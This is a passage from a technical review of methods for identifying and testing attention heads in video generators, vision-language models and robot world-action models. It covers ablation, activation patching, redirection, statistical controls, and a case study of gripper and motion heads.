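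In *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked when and where a video generator represents a motion word such as "dancing". They chose motion heads without using optical flow. For each head, they grouped the output vectors by frame and computed the Calinski–Harabasz index, which is high when the groups are compact and far apart. Heads with a high index counted as motion heads. To map a motion word, the method finds the patch in each frame whose query best matches the word's key, then highlights the patches whose output vectors in the motion heads are similar to that patch's.

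The test set had 504 static-camera clips and 150 different motion words. In the larger CogVideoX model, the maps averaged a localisation score of 0.62, compared with 0.36 to 0.45 for two earlier kinds of map, according to the supplement to *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*. Results in HunyuanVideo and a smaller CogVideoX were similar. The maps evidently locate moving things well. The selection rule is a weaker guide to what a single head does, because a head that only encodes the frame number would also separate the frames. The rule also isn't specific to hands, since "dancing" highlights the dancer.

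*MotionEnhancer* (2026) selects motion-sensitive heads in a version of CogVideoX and uses their attention as a training signal to improve a vision-language model's understanding of motion.

### Which tokens attend to the hand

The choice of Q, the set of tokens whose attention is measured, has been open so far. To support a claim that a model uses the hand to predict the object's motion, Q must contain the object's tokens, or the placeholder tokens where the model is predicting the object. Averaging over all tokens can hide the object's attention to the hand. For example, if the object covers 8 of the 196 patches and gives the hand 60% of its attention, while all other patches attend evenly, the object's own ratio is 11.8 but the average over the frame is only 1.4. The average is also 1.4 for a second head, in which hand patches give 49% of their attention to other hand patches and everything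 else attends evenly. Only the first head could bring information about the hand directly to the object's tokens.

Even with the right choice of Q, the ratio misses indirect routes. One head may copy information from the hand to a patch on the table, and a later head may copy it from there to the cup. Neither head would then have a high ratio for attention from the cup to the hand.

Many published pictures of attention to hands show attention from tokens added to the model rather than from the video's own tokens. *DreamX* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds learned query tokens to a video diffusion model. Four of these tokens summarise each compressed frame, which otherwise has 1,200 tokens, and a decoder has to reconstruct the video from the first frame and the summaries. The query tokens attend strongly to moving hands and grippers in videos of people and robots. This makes sense because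 the first frame already shows the scene, so the summaries only need to supply what changes.

The pictures can't identify a hand-following head because they average over all heads, all four queries and the last seven blocks. Kim and colleagues also set the summaries to zero in eight high-motion clips, and the amount of movement fell to 46% on average. The summaries clearly matter for the generated motion, but the test doesn't distinguish between information taken from the hand and information taken from the object.

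*One Prior, Two Dynamics* has two kinds of attention map. For the first, the researchers gave an unmodified video generator the text "What is the action in the video?" and found, in what they call a qualitative observation, that the attention between text and video followed the active hands. The second kind shows how a learned action query attends to the two frames before and after a change. These maps are more informative than DreamX's averages because they show individual heads. However, the researchers scaled each head's map by its own near-maximum value for the video, so a bright hand might have received half of the attention or only a few per cent. The video tokens in this part of the network also can't attend to the action queries, so information that a query takes from the hand can't reach the cup's tokens there. It affects a prediction only later, when a second network receives the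 inferred action.

*EgoAgent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes first-person video and the person's 3D body pose, and uses one learned query to predict the person's next movement and another to predict the features of the next frame. When the researchers kept the image the same and changed the pose to dribbling, raising, shooting or passing a ball, the predicted features matched images of the corresponding action. The predictions therefore depended on the body's movement, but the model could get that movement from the pose tokens, so a low mask ratio for the hand in the image wouldn't show that such a model's predictions are unaffected by what the hand does.

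### Ordinary videos that separate the explanations

A high ratio for attention from the object to the hand still has several possible explanations. The head may respond to skin, to movement, to whatever is close to the object or to the middle of the picture. In a typical clip of a hand pushing a cup, all of these coincide. Other unedited clips pull them apart:

| Clip | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
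|---|---|---|
| A hand moves some distance from a still object, without touching it | The head attends to the object's surroundings | The ratio falls to about 1 |
| Someone only pretends to move the object | The head responds to the hand or the gesture, whatever the object does | The ratio is as high as in a real push |
| A ball rolls down a slope with no hand in sight | The head attends to a fixed place beside or behind a moving object | Attention goes to the same place, now empty |
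| A toy car crosses the table while a hand pushes a cup | The head attends to whatever moves | The car's ratio is as high as the hand's |
| The hand works near the edge of the frame | The head prefers the centre | Attention stays in the middle |

In first-person video, always guessing the centre of the image predicts gaze well. On the Ego4D dataset, this scored 0.930 on a common measure of gaze prediction, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.958 for GazeFlow. Hands and handled objects are often near the centre too, because people tend to film what they are doing, so a head that always attends to the centre could seem to follow the hand. A simple control is to score each clip's attention against the hand mask from a different clip. If the ratio hardly changes, the head doesn't depend on where the hand is.

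Pretended actions are useful because the hand looks and moves much as it does in a real one. Something-Something has several such classes, including pretending to pick something up. But a model that uses hands sensibly should also attend to a hand that might be about to touch an object, since it can't reliably predict that nothing will happen. A ratio as high as for real actions doesn't show that the head is irrelevant to predicting pushes. A lower ratio is ambiguous because a pretended push usually lacks both the contact and the object's movement, and either absence could explain the drop.

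The clips in such comparisons also differ in their people, rooms and objects. Large samples average out some of these differences, but only editing a video can change the hand and keep everything else the same. Some researchers who study robot models similarly remove the target object and score heads by what changes.

### False hits among hundreds of heads

The encoders that Yang and colleagues compared have 384 heads each. If a researcher tested every head for a preference for hands at the usual 5% significance level, and no head had one, about 19 (384 × 0.05) would still pass by chance. About half of a list of 40 "hand heads" found this way could therefore be false positives.

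The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a head needs a p-value below 0.00013. This makes even one false hit unlikely but may miss weaker heads. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits on the list. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than its rank times 0.05/384, and accepts all heads up to that point.

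A third way is to swap masks between clips. In each round, the researcher pairs every clip with another clip's hand mask, computes the ratio for all 384 heads and records the highest. After a thousand rounds, a head counts as a hit only if its ratio with the correct masks exceeds 95% of these maxima. This method accounts for similarity between heads, and it makes heads that simply prefer the places where hands usually are less likely to count as hits.

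All three corrections should treat the clip as the unit of analysis. Thirty short clips for V-JEPA 2 contain 61,440 tokens, but tokens from the same clip show the same hand in the same room, so the sample size is closer to 30. With thousands of clips, even a ratio of 1.05 may be statistically significant, so the size of the ratio is more informative than its p-value.

Selection also inflates the scores of the heads that pass. Suppose all 384 heads have a true ratio of 1 and chance moves each measured ratio by about 0.2 (one standard deviation). The highest of the 384 will typically be around 1.6, but on new videos the same head will score about 1. Researchers should therefore choose heads on one set of videos and report their scores on another. The people who filmed Something-Something V2 contributed roughly 170 clips each on average, so a random split puts the same hands and kitchens in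 both sets. Splitting by person avoids this. The second set should also exclude clips that the model saw in training.

The same caution applies to the choice of layers. The supplement to *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* reports a score of 0.47 when the maps use all 42 layers and 0.62 when they use a selected 21. The researchers compared several cut-offs for selecting layers, apparently on the same 504 clips that gave the main result. They did not use the highest-scoring cut-off, which reached 0.65, so any gain from tuning on those clips is probably small.

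## Removing, replacing and redirecting heads

Scores such as the mask ratio identify candidate heads. To test whether the model's output depends on any of them, researchers change what a head does while the model runs and compare the result with the normal output. They can remove the head's output, replace it with the same head's output on another video, or force the head to attend elsewhere. Any of these changes can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and it may then fail for reasons unrelated to the head's usual role.

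### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

A head adds one vector per token to the residual stream. Ablation replaces these vectors with something that doesn't depend on the current clip and leaves the rest of the network to run as usual. If E is the model's prediction error, averaged over many clips, then

effect = E(ablated) − E(normal)

| Method | What replaces the head's output | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
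| Zero ablation | Zeros | Zero may be far from anything the head normally produces |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many clips | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Resampled ablation | The head's output on another clip, chosen at random | The other clip brings in information of its own |

Suppose a hand moves left and right equally often, a head outputs 5 for left and 7 for right, and a later layer treats any value below 6 as "left". Zeroing the head then sends a strong "left" signal in every clip. Replacing its output with the mean, 6, favours neither direction, but the later layer never received this value in training. Resampling replaces the output with one from a random clip, so the later layer receives a value it had in training, 5 or 7, but that value matches the hand's direction only half the time.

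*Circuit Breaking* (2023) makes the same point, that zeros can act as a strong signal where they are unusual. Zeroing an irrelevant head can also disturb relevant heads in later layers, because all heads read from the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is harsher than mean ablation, and found that a pruned language model had to keep more of its parts under zero ablation. Mean ablation can be harsher in other networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeroing parts of convolutional image networks did much less damage than setting them to their means. A result is therefore more convincing if it holds under both kinds of ablation.

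The reference clips determine what a mean or resampled ablation removes. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, both methods delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep what is constant. If every reference clip shows a hand, the ablation keeps the information that a hand is present and deletes its position and direction. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position. In videos where hands are usually near the centre, such a mean would retain a little information about where hands tend to be.

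Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that ablation tests whether a head is necessary for a behaviour, not whether it is sufficient. A small effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the head, because other heads may compensate for its loss.

Removing any ten heads may do some damage, so researchers compare the effect of removing the selected heads with that of removing the same number of random heads. Heads differ widely in how much their removal matters, so a single random set is unreliable. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which tests language models, drew five random sets from outside the selected heads and reported confidence intervals. The random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because damage in the first layers affects every later layer.

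### A preregistered test that found no damage

In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) used zero ablation on Open-Sora, a video generator with separate heads for attention within a frame and attention between frames. They trained several versions and tracked the between-frame heads throughout training. Most of these heads spread their attention widely over the 16 frames, but a small minority came to concentrate it, usually on the same frame or its neighbours. One might expect such heads to keep a video coherent.

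Before generating any test videos, the researchers registered a prediction that removing ten of these heads from a model with 448 heads would raise its warp error above that of both the intact model and a model missing ten random heads. Warp error measures how much neighbouring frames still differ after one has been shifted along the optical flow to match the other. Each version of the model generated videos from the same 32 prompts and the same random noise, so the clips could be compared in pairs.

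| Heads removed | Mean warp error | Mean flow (pixels per frame) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0285 | 3.549 |
| Ten selected | 0.0257 | 2.654 |
| Ten random | 0.0254 | 3.227 |

The test detected no damage. Warp error fell, and the one-sided p-values for an increase were 0.983 compared with the intact model and 0.939 compared with removing random heads. Removing random heads also lowered the error, and that drop was statistically significant (p = 0.00022).

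Removing heads is unlikely to have made the videos more coherent. Ablation reduced motion by 25% for the selected heads and 9% for the random ones, and warp error depends heavily on motion, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 within each condition. A frozen video would have almost no warp error, so a fall in motion can hide a loss of coherence. The perceptual difference between neighbouring frames, a second measure, also fell in both conditions, but it has the same weakness.

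Dividing the mean warp error by the mean flow gives 0.0080 for the intact model, 0.0097 without the selected heads and 0.0079 without the random ones. This correction is crude because the error need not grow in proportion to motion, but with it, removing the selected heads no longer looks harmless. Ha and colleagues draw no causal conclusion in either direction. Motion fell more without the selected heads than without the random ones, but they checked this only afterwards, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.062). The control was also a single random draw that didn't match the selected heads by layer. Three of the ten selected heads were in the first two layers, and none of the random heads were.

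### Heads that trace a path without producing it

*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the heads that determine where a moving object goes in Wan2.1, a text-to-video generator. Its main example is a basketball that falls onto a wooden floor and bounces. The study examines the cross-attention heads, in which video tokens attend to the words of the prompt. The version of the model used has 360 of these heads, 12 in each of 30 layers.

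During the first five of 50 denoising steps, attention to the word "basketball" narrowed from several possible places in each frame to one path. The researchers scored how early each head showed this path by taking the share of its attention to "basketball" that fell on the ball's final path and averaging it over the first ten steps.

They then estimated each head's contribution to the output. Ablating heads individually takes a separate run for every head, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one forward and one backward pass:

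effect ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z

Here z is the head's normal output, z′ is its replacement and L is a measure of the model's output. If L rises by 0.3 for each unit of z, and the replacement lowers z by 2, the estimated effect is −0.6. The estimate is exact only when L changes linearly between z and z′. In this study z′ was the head's average output over all positions in the video, and L measured how much of the prompt's influence remained in the ball's region.

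Because these are only estimates, the researchers also zeroed whole groups of heads and looked at the resulting videos:

| Attention traces the path early | Estimated contribution | Result of zeroing the group |
|---|---|---|
| No | Low | The ball didn't move; with the heads of the first two layers left intact, its path was unchanged |
| No | High | The path was unchanged |
| Yes | High | The path collapsed |
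| Yes | Very low | The starting position shifted slightly, but the path was otherwise unchanged |

The last group shows that a head can trace a trajectory without helping to produce it. A cross-attention head computes its queries from the video tokens, so once some heads have written information about the ball into the tokens along its path, those tokens can match the word "basketball" in many other heads. Hand-following heads could arise in the same way.

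The second group shows that heads with a high estimated contribution may also have little effect on motion. Li, Wang and colleagues think that these heads mainly affect static content, such as the appearance of the ball and the background. The first group's effect on motion came from a few very early heads, so random controls need to be matched by layer.

The researchers judged the videos by eye and compared the groups of heads with one another, not with random sets of the same size. The group whose removal destroyed the path was smaller than either of the groups that didn't trace it, so the number of heads removed can't explain the loss of the path. The pattern also held for most other prompts and random seeds they tried, including a block sliding down a slope, but none of the described scenes involved a hand.

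### Activation patching between matched videos

Activation patching copies part of the network's activity from one video, the source, into a run on another, the target. For a hand-following head, the source might show a hand pushing a cup quickly and the target the same hand pushing it slowly. If y is the predicted displacement of the cup, then

recovery = (y_patched − y_target) / (y_source − y_target)

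If the model predicts 8 pixels for the source, 2 for the target and 5 for the target after patching, the recovery is 0.5. One control is to patch random heads from the same layers. Another is to patch from a second source clip with the same slow push as the target, which should change the prediction little.

In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) applied the method to ViViT, a 12-layer video transformer trained to classify actions. The source clip showed a bowling strike and the target clip showed a gutter ball. ViViT correctly labelled both "bowling", so Chereddy measured the difference between them in the last layer's activity rather than in the label. Chereddy then patched one whole attention block or MLP block at a time and measured how much of that difference each restored. From the fifth to the eleventh layer, attention blocks restored 38–54% and MLP blocks 42–60%. MLP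 blocks restored more in each of these layers except the eleventh. Chereddy concluded that attention gathers evidence and the MLPs combine it into a representation of success.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the formula divides the length of the change caused by the patch by the length of the original difference, and uses direction only to choose the sign. Suppose the original difference is (10, 0) and the patch produces the change (1, 5). The formula gives 51%, although the patch has restored only 10% of the difference and most of its effect is in another direction. A high score therefore shows that a block has a large effect on the last layer, but that effect may have little to do with strikes.

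A single pair of videos also can't separate the outcome from other differences between the clips, such as the background or the timing of the throw. A linear classifier distinguished the two clips perfectly from the first layer onwards, which Chereddy attributes to superficial differences. The later layers may carry such differences too, and Chereddy acknowledges that background textures might explain the result. The experiment can support the claims that ViViT represents these two clips differently and that patching these blocks changes its last layer. A claim about strikes in general would need many pairs, with patches between two different strikes as a control. Chereddy patched whole blocks, so the results can't be attributed to individual heads.

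In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a much tighter design to study Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Each image was a row of panels containing a shape and a letter, and the question was which letter was inside a certain shape. They built the source and target so that each kind of information a patch might carry would lead to a different letter. One letter meant that the patch had copied the source's answer, another that it had carried over which panel to read, and a third that it had changed nothing.

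The researchers ranked all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs, used another 100 pairs to choose how many heads to patch, and reported results on 500 new pairs. When they patched the queries of the best 32 heads, the model read the letter from the panel that the source indicated in 74.0% of cases. Patching the same number of random heads from the same layers never had this effect.

The design could be adapted to video. The source video could show a hand moving up while a ball elsewhere rolls left, and the target video a hand pushing a cup to the right. If patching a head makes the model predict that the cup will move up, the head carried the hand's direction. If the model predicts that the cup will move left, the head carried the ball's direction. If the prediction doesn't change, either the head carried neither direction or the model didn't use what it carried. Researchers could also patch only the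 values, which keeps the head's attention weights and replaces the information it retrieves.

Patching combines activity from two real videos, but the result can still be unlike anything the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with vectors that normally lie on or inside a circle of radius 1, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first component of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41 and lies outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it may also activate pathways that normal inputs never use, in which case the patch can produce the expected output for the wrong reason.

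*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, checks for this by measuring how far a patched vector a is from the normal activity of the same component, which has mean μ and covariance Σ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, it flags vectors with D above 2. This cut-off would be too strict for the output of a whole head, because D is typically about √64 = 8 for a normally distributed vector with 64 components. It is safer to set the cut-off from the distances of ordinary vectors on clips that weren't used to estimate μ and Σ.

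### Forcing a head to look elsewhere

Redirection keeps a head working but changes which tokens it attends to. Before the softmax, the researcher adds a number b to the scores of the chosen tokens, which multiplies their weights by eᵇ relative to the others. If the hand's tokens receive 10% of a head's attention, adding 2 to their scores raises their share to 45%. In their motion-transfer system, Jung and colleagues added only 0.1 to the score of each patch's best match in another frame.

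The clearest test of redirection comes from models that describe images rather than predict video. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each of the model's 1,152 heads by how much attention it gave the panel being asked about, and selected the top 100. They then forced all of these heads' image attention onto one panel, left their attention to the text unchanged, and asked what was happening in the strip. A language model judged which panel the answer described.

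Across 500 new strips, with each panel as the target once, the model's answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases. Guessing would give 16.7%, and redirecting random heads gave 14.6%. The result also depended on the number of heads redirected. Five heads gave 36%, and accuracy peaked at 100 heads before declining. Redirecting all 1,152 reduced the match to 0.9%, because the model no longer produced usable text. A researcher who tried only one number of heads could easily miss the effect or mistake general damage for it.

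The method also worked on ordinary photographs, where the model named the targeted object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads. The figure was 61.7% for small objects. Gandikota and Bau explain that small objects cover too few tokens for the change to have its full effect, which could also be a problem for hands in video.

Redirection shows that heads can steer the output, but the model may not depend on them. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked their 32 heads from attending to the image, 88.2% of the answers stayed the same, because information about the letter had already reached other tokens. The share fell to 2.6% only when they blocked that route too. Their 32 heads, chosen by patching, redirected the answer more often than the 100 chosen by attention in *Gaze Heads* (74.0% against 64.2%), though 23 of the 32 were also among the 100. Attention scores can narrow the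 search, but interventions are better for choosing the final heads.

An informative redirection test for a hand-following head would use a clip with two hands moving in opposite directions, one of them pushing a cup. If redirecting the head from the pushing hand to the other hand reverses the cup's predicted direction, the head passes on information that the model uses to predict the cup's motion. If the prediction only becomes blurred or erratic, the forced attention may have disrupted the model. Redirecting the head to an empty part of the table, and redirecting random heads to the other hand, would help distinguish between these explanations.

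### Measuring the object's predicted motion

The claim at stake is that the model needs the head to predict how the object moves. The outcome should therefore be the error in the object's predicted motion, reported separately from the errors on the hand and the background. For a region R,

E_R = (1/|R|) Σ |F̂(i) − F(i)|, summed over the points i in R

where F(i) is the true displacement of a point and F̂(i) the predicted one.

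A single average over the frame can hide the difference between a specific effect and general damage. Suppose the object covers 4% of the frame, the hand 6% and the background 90%:

| Error in pixels | Object | Hand | Background | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Without head A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Without head B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

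Removing either head raises the overall error by the same amount, but only head A matters for predicting the object's motion. If the error rises on both the hand and the object, the model may no longer be tracking the hand, which may in turn cause the error on the object. If the error rises everywhere, the intervention has probably damaged the model more generally.

Researchers should take the points from the object's outline in the last frame the model sees, then follow them in both the true and predicted videos. An outline taken from the altered prediction could miss an object that has vanished or drifted away. Unlike warp error, this measure gives a worse score to a frozen prediction, provided the object moves in the true video. Reporting speed and direction separately shows whether an ablation slowed the object or sent it the wrong way.

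When a generator starts from a single image, many continuations are plausible, so there may be no true path to compare with. Researchers can instead compare the altered model's video with the one the intact model generates from the same noise, although a difference is not necessarily an error. Models that predict representations produce no pixels to measure, so researchers can use a probe trained on the intact model to estimate the object's displacement, but an ablation may also push the features outside the range in which the probe works. In a robot model, researchers can also measure the chosen action, but a robot may fail at a task even when it predicts the object's motion correctly.

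## Gripper and motion heads in robot models: a full case

World-action models jointly predict future video and choose a robot's actions, so researchers can remove a head and see whether the robot still succeeds. The robot's gripper usually causes the motion. In *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) selected two groups of heads in these models, removed each group, and then fine-tuned the models through the selected heads.

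### How video heads connect to action heads

Most of the tests use Zero-WAM, a model that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built from the video generator Wan 2.2. Zero-WAM has one transformer for video tokens and another for action tokens, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The video transformer has 30 layers with 24 heads each, for a total of 720.

The two transformers exchange information only in the attention layers. Each action head computes its own queries but reads the video through the keys and values of the video head with the same number in the same layer. For example, action head 5 in layer 10 reads from video head 5 in layer 10. Choosing a set of video heads therefore also selects the matching action heads.

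Zero-WAM receives a video of a person doing the task. In each short step, it generates the next stretch of robot video, then works out the actions that would produce it. The model isn't given the gripper's motion in advance, so it has to predict the gripper's path and the object's path in the same video.

### Removing the next target from a head's attention

The first group consists of heads that depend on the place where the gripper will next grasp or release something. To find them, Zhu and colleagues took the token T at that place, set the head's attention to it to zero, and scaled up the remaining weights so that they again added up to 1. They then measured how much the head's output changed:

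D(T) = ‖O − O₋T‖² / ‖O‖²

O is the head's normal output, averaged over all the video tokens in the frame, and O₋T is the same average without the target. For a single query, the difference O − O₋T equals a(v − u), where a is the attention weight on the target, v is the target's value vector and u is the weighted average of the other value vectors. The score is high only if the target receives a good share of the attention and v also differs from u. An attention map shows a but not the difference between v and u.

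Here is an example with made-up numbers. A head gives half of its attention to the target, whose value vector is (3, 1), and half to other tokens, whose value vectors average (1, 1). Its output is (2, 1), which becomes (1, 1) without the target. The squared change is 1 and the squared length of the original output is 5, so D(T) = 0.2.

Removing any token changes the output a little, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement with four other tokens from the same frame. If the made-up head gave the following values, its log ratios would be:

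| Token removed instead | Rival explanation | D (made up) | ln(0.2/D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random token | The head reacts to any removal | 0.01 | 3.00 |
| A token as far from the gripper as the target | The head attends to the gripper's surroundings | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| The previous target | The head tracks where the robot has been | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| The target after next | The head attends to every place that matters for the task | 0.10 | 0.69 |

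The head's score is the smallest of the four ratios:

S = min over c of log(E[D(T)] / E[D(C_c)])

C_c is the control token and E is the average over frames. The head in the example scores 0.69. If removing the previous target had changed its output by 0.25, its score would have been ln(0.2/0.25) = −0.22, however well it did on the other three controls, because the score is the minimum across all four.

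The simulator records when and where each contact happens, so the researchers could project those places onto the camera image without labelling them manually. They ranked all 720 heads by this score and called the top 24 next-interaction heads. One of them attends to the object before the grasp, then shifts towards the place where the robot will put it down.

The score shows that these heads depend on where the gripper is going, but a head could also depend heavily on the gripper itself and still score well. None of the four controls is the gripper, and the random and equidistant tokens exclude it by design.

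Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar head in π0.5, a robot model that chooses actions from images and an instruction. In *Your Model Already Knows*, they scored each head by its attention to the object the robot was reaching for or, once the robot held it, to the destination. Only a few heads scored high. The researchers used the best one in a safety filter that treats everything except the current target as an obstacle. When obstacles moved, the robot hit something in about 27% of episodes, compared with 71% for a filter that kept using the obstacle's starting position. Much of that improvement must come from tracking the obstacles. The head is a useful sign of where the gripper is going, but the researchers didn't change the model, so their results don't show that the robot needs the head.

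Averaging over heads can hide such precise attention. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Foresight Actionable*, averaged the attention from action tokens to video in another world-action model. The resulting maps usually highlighted the rough area of the robot's hands but often missed the point of contact. In one example, the robot had to pick up a banana with its right hand, and the attention strayed to the idle left hand and the table. The team also replaced the video features at each location in turn with their mean to see which replacement changed the action most. In the example they show, the location with the largest effect was a person in the background.

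### Choosing the motion heads

To find the second group, the motion heads, Zhu and colleagues computed the average displacement that each head's attention implies between neighbouring frames and compared its direction with optical flow. They counted only tokens that moved by more than a quarter of a token's width, which excludes the still background. They then selected the 48 heads with the best scores.

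The displacement maps of these heads follow the robot's arm and gripper as well as the objects it handles. As with the motion heads in video generators, a head can score high without any attention from the object to the gripper.

In Zero-WAM, the motion heads and next-interaction heads do not overlap, and heads that score high on one measure tend to score low on the other. Both groups are concentrated in the middle layers. The choice of motion heads was already stable with one demonstration per task, while the choice of next-interaction heads became more consistent with more demonstrations.

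### What the robot does without them

The removal test used a version of Zero-WAM fine-tuned on 43 simulated two-armed tasks and evaluated on six others. Zhu and colleagues set the selected heads' outputs on the robot's video tokens to zero and left the human demonstration and the action transformer alone. Each condition had 1,800 attempts.

| Heads removed | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 57.89% |
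| 24 random | 53.89% |
| 24 next-interaction | 40.61% |
| 48 random | 47.39% |
| 48 motion | 0.94% |

Removing the next-interaction heads lowered the robot's success rate by 17 percentage points, while removing random heads lowered it by 4. Without the next-interaction heads, the robot often closed its gripper in the wrong place and missed the object. Without the motion heads, objects in the predicted video moved as ghostly blurs, and the robot stalled and succeeded in 17 of 1,800 attempts.

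Zhu and colleagues write that both groups mattered substantially more than random heads on every task, but their figures include an exception. Removing the next-interaction heads hardly affected placing an empty cup, where the success rate went from 91.3% to 90.3%. On a task with a stamp, removing them lowered the rate from 73.3% to 38.0%, though removing 24 random heads instead also lowered it, to 52.0%. Tasks vary a good deal in how much they depend on these heads, which the average does not show.

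A success rate of 0.94% also makes it hard to tell what kind of damage occurred. A model that can no longer predict how a grasped cup moves and a model that can no longer generate coherent video would both score close to zero. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) makes this point with the language model GPT-2, which got 0% of some arithmetic problems right before anyone removed a head. Its accuracy couldn't fall further, but the probability it gave to the right answer could still rise or fall.

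Prediction losses on recorded episodes are more informative. Removing the 24 next-interaction heads raised the action loss but left the video loss close to the random controls. Removing the motion heads raised both losses substantially. The motion heads therefore matter for generating video in general. Zero-WAM derives its actions from that video, which helps explain why the robot fails so completely without them. Success can also be a poor measure of what the robot did. The researchers dropped a seventh task, opening a microwave, because in about 90% of the successes accidental contact swung the door open.

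### Weaker effects in other models

Zhu and colleagues repeated the search and the removal in four more world-action models, this time on tasks the models had seen in training. The number of heads removed varied by model and group, but each random set was the same size as its selected group.

| Success (%) | Intact | Random heads | Next-interaction heads | Random heads | Motion heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
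| Fast-WAM | 91.9 | 90.0 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 90.5 |
| Motus | 88.7 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 75.8 |
| OpenWAM-α | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.9 | 99.4 | 98.5 |
| Cosmos3-Edge | 98.0 | 81.9 | 51.7 | 96.6 | 37.5 |

Only Cosmos3-Edge shows effects as large as those in Zero-WAM. In Motus, removing the next-interaction heads hurt performance 0.4 points more than removing random heads. With 5,000 attempts in each condition, chance could easily produce this gap.

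The models' designs may explain the weak effects. *Motus* (2025) describes a separate branch, built on a vision-language model, that is good at locating objects. The action tokens can find the next target through this branch, without the video heads. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict video in training but skips that step when it controls a robot, so its motion heads have no sequence of future frames to connect. OpenWAM-α does predict future frames, but its action tokens can also read the current image directly, and the robot looks again after 10 of the 32 planned actions, so errors in the predicted motion have little time to build up.

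These explanations are plausible, but Zhu and colleagues arrived at them after seeing the results. Making OpenWAM-α carry out all 32 actions before it receives a new observation would test one of them. If that explanation is right, the motion heads should matter more under this condition.

### Fine-tuning only the selected heads

HeadLight, the fine-tuning method that gives the project its name, adjusts the 24 next-interaction heads in the video transformer. It leaves the 48 motion heads unchanged and adjusts the action heads that read from them, so that the actions follow the predicted motion more closely. The adjusted heads make up 1.1% of Zero-WAM's parameters.

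| What the researchers fine-tuned | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.95% |
| The whole model | 57.89% |
| Small updates to all attention heads (LoRA) | 58.66% |
| The same number of random heads | 57.33% |
| The selected heads (HeadLight) | 62.28% |

Random heads account for about 12 of the 17 points gained. Choosing the heads by function adds the other 5, a modest but useful gain given that results varied by about 2 points between runs. Neither group alone did as well as both together. The next-interaction heads reached 56.2%, against 52.2% for random heads, and the action heads paired with the motion heads reached 56.1%, against 54.3%. HeadLight also had the highest score on LingBot-VA, a related model, with 38.2% compared with 34.1% for LoRA. On a real robot arm running Zero-WAM, HeadLight succeeded in 55 of 80 attempts at new tasks, compared with 48 for LoRA.

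This is good evidence that the selected heads are useful ones to train. It is weaker evidence about what those heads do in the original model, because fine-tuning can give a head a new role or strengthen one it barely had.

### How the random heads were matched

The selected heads cluster in the middle layers. In the robot tests on the four additional models, Zhu and colleagues drew the random heads uniformly from all layers. For Zero-WAM, they say only that the random sets were the same size as the selected ones. They describe matching the random heads to the selected heads by layer only for the offline tests of prediction loss. Some of the gap in success could therefore come from the importance of the middle layers rather than the selected heads' particular roles.

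*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies the usual remedy to a language model whose selected heads were more common in late layers. For each layer that lost k selected heads, the control removed k other heads from the same layer. This method cannot be used when more than half of a layer's heads are selected, because too few others remain. Zero-WAM has 24 heads per layer, so the method allows at most 12 selected heads in each.

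Layer-matched random sets of heads can still differ widely. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, redirected the attention of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and measured how much more likely the right answer became when the heads attended to the right region instead of a wrong one. Individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. None of the 12 sets chosen by attention reliably beat such controls, including sets chosen in the same way as the gaze heads that Gandikota and Bau redirected. When Kadir and Sonntag instead stopped heads from attending to the image, random sets had almost no effect, and the two best selected sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above 250 random sets.

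Removal may thus need fewer random draws than redirection, but the robot results call for caution. In Cosmos3-Edge, removing one random set of 30 heads lowered performance by 16 points, while removing another of 19 heads lowered it by just over 1. A 46-point gap, like the one for Zero-WAM's motion heads, would probably remain if the random sets were better matched, but the 13-point gap for the next-interaction heads is less certain to.

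Even well-matched controls can't show what a head does. Huang selected five heads in GPT-2 that mattered for copying words, and removing them did more damage than removing any of 1,000 random sets matched by layer. But removing them also harmed arithmetic, and a larger rerun showed no reliable sign that they mattered more for copying than random heads did (p = 0.274).

### Testing the link from gripper to object

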